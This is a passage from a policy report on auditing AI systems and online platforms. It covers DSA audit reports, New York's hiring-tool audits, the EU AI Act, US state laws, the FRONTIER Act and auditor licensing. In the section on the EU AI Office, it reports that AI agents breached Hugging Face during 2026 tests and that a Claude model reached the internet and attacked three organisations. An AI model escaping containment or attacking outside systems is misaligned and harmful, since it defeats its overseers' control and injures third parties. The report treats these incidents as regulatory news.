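The audits worked best when they checked one record against another. Zornetta, who also reviewed all nineteen, reports that Zalando's auditor applied the company's methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those in its public transparency report. Booking.com had misreported the number of orders it received from governments about illegal products. LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems behind its figures, so its auditor couldn't verify them. An outsider with only black-box access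 would have found any of this very difficult to discover.

### Withheld opinions and the case of X

Auditors withheld opinions on some of the most important duties because the Commission was already investigating compliance with them. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on assessing systemic risks and protecting minors. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes the large accounting firms, had advised its members to do this in many cases.

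The auditors say they skipped duties under investigation because the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Their stated reason is partly sound, because reasonable assurance is a demanding standard and an open investigation suggests that contrary evidence may exist. But Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a duty for this reason, and EY itself said that Meta had cooperated fully. Auditors could at least publish their tests and findings, and state that their conclusion rests only on the evidence they saw.

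X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did give conclusions despite an open investigation. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the management of systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but it never produced that assessment. X's policy was to limit the reach of borderline posts instead of removing them. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a way to reduce risk, when leaving the posts up could also create risk.

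X declined to follow these recommendations, citing the investigation, uncertainty about the law and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second round. BDO withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation.

This looks like an attempt to escape criticism, as Albert argues, but the evidence is circumstantial. Platforms may change auditors, and regular changes can protect independence. AliExpress, the only other platform of the nineteen to switch, moved to FTI. FTI was not always strict. It found that X complied with the duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already preliminarily found that X did not. Still, the DSA let a platform replace a critical auditor with one likely to say less, and the public lost an independent opinion on the disputed duties.

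The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches of transparency rules, not for its handling of systemic risks. X is contesting the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Where EY withheld audit opinions on Meta, the pressure on the company came from the European Commission's investigation. In the first round, EY gave no opinion on Meta's duties to assess and reduce risks. On 3 December 2026, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that Meta had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission said the risk had stayed largely unchanged through four annual risk assessments. EY had also withheld opinions on Facebook's systems for reporting illegal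 content and handling complaints. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* reports that Meta later agreed to improve those systems.

### Did the second round show improvement?

The case that compliance has improved comes mainly from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 services. Between the first and second rounds, positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Negative conclusions about recommender systems fell to zero. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact, a magazine linked to KPMG, calls this a measurable improvement in compliance.

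KPMG has an interest in what its report concludes, because it conducts DSA audits and advertises its expertise in DSA compliance. The report still includes unfavourable results. Nineteen of the 23 services still received a negative overall opinion, and the share of negative conclusions on whether services notify people of decisions about content they reported rose from 15% to 43%.

Two reviews of the same nineteen first-round reports disagree by more than the 5-point improvement KPMG reports, which is a better reason to doubt the trend than KPMG's interest in it. Zornetta's figures add up to 1,063 positive conclusions, 93 partly positive and 39 negative. That makes 3% negative, whereas KPMG found 11%. Zornetta's totals omit at least one negative conclusion, for Zalando, but this omission is far too small to explain the difference. The two reviews may have divided the duties differently or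 classified mixed conclusions differently.

KPMG's percentages also leave out withheld conclusions. If an auditor gives a negative conclusion one year and withholds its conclusion the next, the share of negatives falls even if the platform has changed nothing. X had nine of the 39 negative conclusions in Zornetta's count and none in KPMG's second-round figures. Some of those nine problems may have been fixed, but part of the apparent improvement probably comes from the change of auditor.

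Auditors' overall opinions are also inconsistent. X's second audit contained no negative conclusion on any single duty, but BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. EY gave no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram for the same reason.

Some improvements are more concrete. KPMG reports that several platforms have stopped showing any ads to minors, and that advertising archives, which let the public see who paid for an ad, have become more complete. The audits can't show whether the platforms made these changes because of the audits, the Commission's investigations or public criticism.

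Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the third round in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December 2026, when it was still incomplete. Most companies now compare their protection of minors with guidelines the Commission published in 2025, which gives auditors a standard the platforms didn't write. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running because Pornhub still refused to verify ages across its site. Pornhub argues that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. It has kept FTI as its auditor but has not changed its policy after the two negative opinions.

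The scope of the audits is also growing. The third round includes a code on disinformation for the first time. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services it supervises, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Auditors will then have to assess a language model, and they would learn very little about its answers by inspecting menus and policies.

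### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 takes almost the opposite approach, prescribing a calculation and little else. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed an independent audit from the past year before using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

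The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although the employer may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

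If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a difference among the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, 3% of the women get an interview compared with 7% of the men, a ratio of 0.43.

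The groups that auditors must compare are not defined by age or disability, so a New York audit of the earlier US example would report a ratio of 1 for both sexes and miss the low rate for women aged 50 and over. Auditors may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable figures but leaves the smallest groups unprotected.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules human judgement. An employer whose recruiters also read the résumés could decide that its screening model falls outside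 the law, and outsiders could not easily check.

Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may be that fair, but the published audits probably aren't representative, because an employer with a bad result has good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors and others working under the law. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

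The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

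### Which steps the two laws cover

Neither law produces a complete audit by the standards of the earlier sections:

| Step | DSA audits | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling behaviour | Some samples, but few broad tests of algorithms | Selection rates from past decisions or test data |
| Searching subgroups | No systematic search | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations |
| Covering places | Sampling must consider region and language | No separate figures by place |
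| Confirming the model and tracking changes | Mostly checks at one moment | No check for changes during the year |
| Checking that users get the same answers | Little sign of it in the public reports | Past decisions are real, but the employer or vendor supplies them |
| Using inside access | Broad legal right, used mainly for documents and procedures | No comparable right |
| Tracing responsibility | The platform | The employer, even if a vendor built the tool |

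The DSA's defenders can fairly say that its audits have exposed false figures, made platforms document their decisions and given the Commission a list of problems to pursue. The best argument for Local Law 144, which relies on publicity, is that everyone can see how the auditor calculated the result. An applicant can roughly compare two employers that publish ratios of 0.95 and 0.70, but nobody can compare positive audit opinions on two platforms' recommender systems in the same way.

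The DSA's gaps are easier to fix than New York's because DSA auditors already have the right to run the missing tests, while even a conscientious auditor in New York might never get the data. For the screening model, the right DSA auditors have would let an auditor compare the three hosts' live answers and examine rejected applicants' records.

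## How regulators' powers and the rules for auditors are changing

Auditors of the screening model can't use the DSA's audit rights, because the model's provider doesn't run a large online platform. Newer rules cover some of the companies behind the model. The European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, and lawmakers in the United States are writing rules for auditors. Most of the new rules concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody make a weapon, and would do little for a rejected applicant in Munich. But they determine who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and what happens after a bad result, and later laws on hiring software could copy them.

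### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It can require documents from a provider and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give technical access to the model, which can include its source code. The provider doesn't choose the evaluator, and the Commission gets the results directly. After a bad result, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider, including for refusing access, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

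Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise tests by outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves. A company that searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any may skip the outside tests.

So far the Commission has only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and a Claude model reached the internet and attacked three organisations. In October the AI Office asked both developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently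 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Stanciuc reports that legal experts questioned the Commission's authority because both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources replied that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act lends this some support, since providers of the most capable models must assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But that duty applies to models on the market, so the outcome may depend on whether the models that escaped were already on the market. The Act also excludes tests in real-world conditions from the exemption, but that term refers to planned trials outside the laboratory and probably doesn't cover an agent breaking out of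 a closed test.

The German regulator would use other parts of the Act for the screening model itself. National authorities supervise high-risk systems such as hiring software. They can demand documentation and training data, and source code if those aren't enough. However, no outside auditor has to examine the model before it goes on sale, because the Act lets providers of hiring software assess their own compliance. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027.

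### State laws on auditors

In 2026, three US states passed laws on outside AI audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. Its publisher, Transparency Coalition, is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills.

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to have an independent audit every year. It also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, so the public should at least learn of bad results. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies the audit requirement as the main difference between this law and those of California and New York.

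California started by regulating auditors. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for them, and AB 1405 creates a state register and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. As the coalition describes them, neither law requires companies to hire an auditor. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

California's older law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* defends this approach because acting too early can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people unprotected, but it concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors, objects in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*,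 that governments still rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has a more detailed proposal. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of audit.

The first is a yearly check on whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. It applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million. The auditor has access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking.

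The second applies only to developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. These developers must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. Under the bill, measures are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It is hard to see how anyone could measure either reliably.

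An IVO must report at least every six months. It sends the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't press for changes before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. A developer that fails to answer faces fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, though the department could write rules that make some corrections mandatory.

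If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill.

The public would see a redacted IVO report, while federal officials could read the full version and review whether the redactions were justified. METR's readers lacked that power when Anthropic removed most of its key evidence.

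The bill's scope has a serious flaw because it covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, as the company's Jared Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it. However, the bill explicitly covers models that a developer uses only internally, which avoids some of the EU's dispute about research.

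CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, and that this is the first time the company has endorsed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that another sponsor wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models.

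Progress in the House has been slow. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July but lists no vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

One obstacle is that the bill would override state laws on auditing catastrophic risk, including Illinois's. Republican Representative Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter" when a draft appeared in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. State rules on how employers use AI would stay in force, so New York City's hiring audits probably would too.

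### The White House accord

The Trump administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the administration. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

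On 3 December, the companies set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each to hire an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for each to have minimum standards for its internal controls (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors may start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

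| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Access | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | Technical access, possibly source code | The Commission | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Set by law | The public, under the law's publication rules | Publicity, at least |
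| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | Records, staff and systems | Officials and the public, with redactions | Possible fines for breaking its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from a licensed list | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Officials in full, the public with redactions | A required response, and suspension if the risk is imminent |
| White House accord | The company | No terms among the dated pledges | An independent board committee reviews compliance | No legal penalty |

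The government also reviews some models itself, under a confidential voluntary framework linked to a June executive order. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework includes a 30-day review, during which companies hold the model in a high-security setting and limit their own employees' access. Makers of open-weight models don't know whether they can submit them, and some fear that customers will switch to closed models with government approval. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president to publish the framework. Outsiders can't tell what a pass means without seeing the criteria, though some secrecy about test questions is reasonable.

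### Should auditors need a licence?

Licensing would let a regulator exclude incompetent auditors and remove those that miss serious problems. Fathom argues that competing licensed IVOs would keep improving their methods, whereas a test written into law would soon be out of date.

Competition among IVOs improves their accuracy only if somebody notices their mistakes. Suppose an IVO approves six developers for five years and no catastrophe happens. Those 30 developer-years are still compatible, by the 3/n rule, with a yearly risk of about 10% for each developer. A careless IVO would probably have the same record as a careful one, and developers could choose between them on price or leniency. The bill would revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. That might make IVOs stricter,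 or they might recommend a long list of precautions to protect themselves.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Licensing auditors based on their performance would work better for hiring audits, because a regulator can send some of the same résumés again and check the auditor's answers.

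Requiring a licence can also exclude useful people. Academics without one produced most of the methods and experiments described earlier. California's ban on unregistered audits may affect them, depending on how the state defines an audit. A safer rule would require a licence only for audits that fulfil a legal duty and leave everyone else free to test.

Licensing also takes time. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. If the first IVO got its licence that October, the largest developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029.

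### Who should pay?

The DSA and the FRONTIER Act both ban fees that depend on an audit's result. But the audited company still chooses its auditor, and an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on how the way auditors are chosen and paid affects their reports comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even though the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment made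 these changes together, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

For the screening model, the regulator could charge providers a levy, assign an auditor and repeat some of the auditor's queries. This would reduce lenient reporting and make it harder for providers to shop around for auditors, which licensing might encourage. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge which auditors are competent, and the provider would lose control over who sees its weights. With few qualified auditors available, random assignment could send a specialist in weapons risks to assess a hiring model.

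### Rotation and liability

The DSA limits an auditor to ten years in a row because a new auditor may question assumptions that the old one had stopped noticing. The FRONTIER Act's audit provisions set no limit, though the Commerce Department could add one for IVOs in its conflict-of-interest rules. Frequent changes waste knowledge because each new auditor has to learn the system. US rules for financial audits allow the firm to stay but require a new lead partner every five years. That would suit a field with few firms, although the firm would still depend on the same client.

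Rotation can also help a company get rid of a critical auditor, as X may have done. A regulator could prevent this with fixed terms that a company can't end early without permission, but a company with an incompetent auditor would then take longer to replace it.

Liability is a harder problem because few auditors could pay for even one catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Without protection from lawsuits over such events, there might be no IVOs to hire. The bill would shield IVOs from claims for the resulting losses, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if the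 IVO had lied in its report.

That goes too far, because a cap on damages would also make the risk insurable while leaving careless IVOs with something to lose. Under the bill, an IVO could lose its licence, but the fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers. Transparency Coalition points to reputation as another deterrent, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But the threat to Andersen's reputation had not stopped it from approving them.

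Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described proposals to give developers some legal protection if they joined a voluntary testing scheme and proved they met its standards. This would encourage companies to accept audits, but it would also make a lenient audit much more valuable to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

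### Protecting independent researchers

Researchers can test things that no company has hired an auditor to examine. Under the DSA, researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The Commission fined X partly for refusing researchers access to public data. The FRONTIER Act gives similar researchers no access.

Auditors also need legal protection, because testing a screening model through an ordinary employer's account may break the host's terms of use. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create false profiles on job websites to test for discrimination. A US federal court found that breaking a site's terms would not alone be a crime under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract.

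A law could protect researchers who report their findings responsibly and avoid collecting personal data. This would reduce the risk that a provider recognises the official auditor and gives it special answers, since any customer might be a tester. Providers object that attackers could claim to be researchers. Registering research accounts with the regulator would address that objection, but only if the provider doesn't know which accounts are registered.

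### Yearly audits, monitoring and technical staff

At the earlier estimate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, the chance that at least one of the screening model's three endpoints changes before the next audit is

$$1 - e^{-3 \times 0.86 \times t}$$

where $t$ is the number of years between audits. The chance falls from 92% with yearly audits to 72% with six-monthly ones and 19% with monthly ones. But a full audit every month would be expensive. Automated monitoring is far cheaper, though each alarm needs someone to investigate it.

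The FRONTIER Act combines periodic and continuous auditing. An IVO reports every six months and must also send a supplement within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding is no longer valid. A yearly audit has a clear end, after which the company can plan and outsiders can compare results. The most favourable evidence for that model under the DSA comes from KPMG, which sells such audits. An auditor who stays all year learns of changes sooner but may start to think like an employee. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that some proposals would go further and place outside assessors inside AI companies.

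Regulators also need staff who can understand audit reports. New York City's enforcement department, for example, missed most of the possible violations that the state's auditors found. A regulator with its own specialists can challenge an auditor's methods, repeat tests and notice missing evidence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorise its funding.

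The work would take a lot of staff. METR's study of one question at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Studying the same question twice a year at all six companies in the White House accord would take 324 person-weeks, or about seven full-time employees.

Regulators also have to compete with AI companies for these people. Since working on Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, one writer has moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. Another writer went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Requiring officials to wait before joining a company they supervised would reduce conflicts of interest but make the government jobs less attractive.

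### Working across borders

The regulators in the running example could save effort by sharing some of their work. Generated résumés contain no real applicant's data, so Germany, India and the United States could exchange them freely. Sharing them risks a leak, though, and a provider that gets the test set can prepare for it. If each of the EU's 27 national regulators had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be $1-0.98^{27}$, or 42%. One regulator could instead keep the set and run the tests for the others, but they would have to trust its results, and a provider could more easily recognise its network addresses.

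Real applicants' records are harder to share because EU law allows personal data to be transferred abroad only with safeguards. Regulators don't need the records for most comparisons. The four counts used to calculate a demographic parity gap are enough, as long as none is small enough to identify someone.

Trade secrets create another barrier. Under the AI Act, EU authorities can share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. Under the FRONTIER Act's audit provisions, reports go to federal officials and to state attorneys general who ask for them, but not to foreign regulators. Germany would therefore see only the redacted version unless the two governments made a separate arrangement. Negotiating one takes time, and every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

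A regulator could also accept another country's audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that four measures recur in US and foreign laws on frontier models, including safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment. These common measures might give regulators a basis for recognising each other's audits of catastrophic risk. Developers would then not have to answer the same questions several times, but any mistake in an audit would affect every regulator that accepted it. If two independent audits each have a 20% chance of missing a problem, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If the second regulator accepts the first audit instead of doing its own, the chance stays at 20%.

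A lead regulator would give the provider a single authority to deal with and avoid conflicting orders. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base usually leads, so Ireland's regulator is responsible for many of the largest technology companies. Critics say it has been slow and lenient. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Other countries' regulators objected, and after their joint board issued a binding decision in 2021, Ireland's regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million. Letting other regulators object can therefore correct a lead regulator's leniency, but it makes cases take longer.

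Regulators could sensibly divide the work of auditing the screening model by type of evidence. One regulator could examine the weights, the training data and the provider's records, because these are the same everywhere. Each country would still measure the gap among its own applicants and check the endpoint that its employers use. The EU already divides the work roughly this way, with the Commission supervising general-purpose models and national authorities supervising hiring software. No authority can assign such roles across Germany, India and the United States, so their regulators would have to agree on them. Until they do, a New York audit would give the German regulator selection rates for American applicants, and the regulator would still have to test the German endpoint itself.
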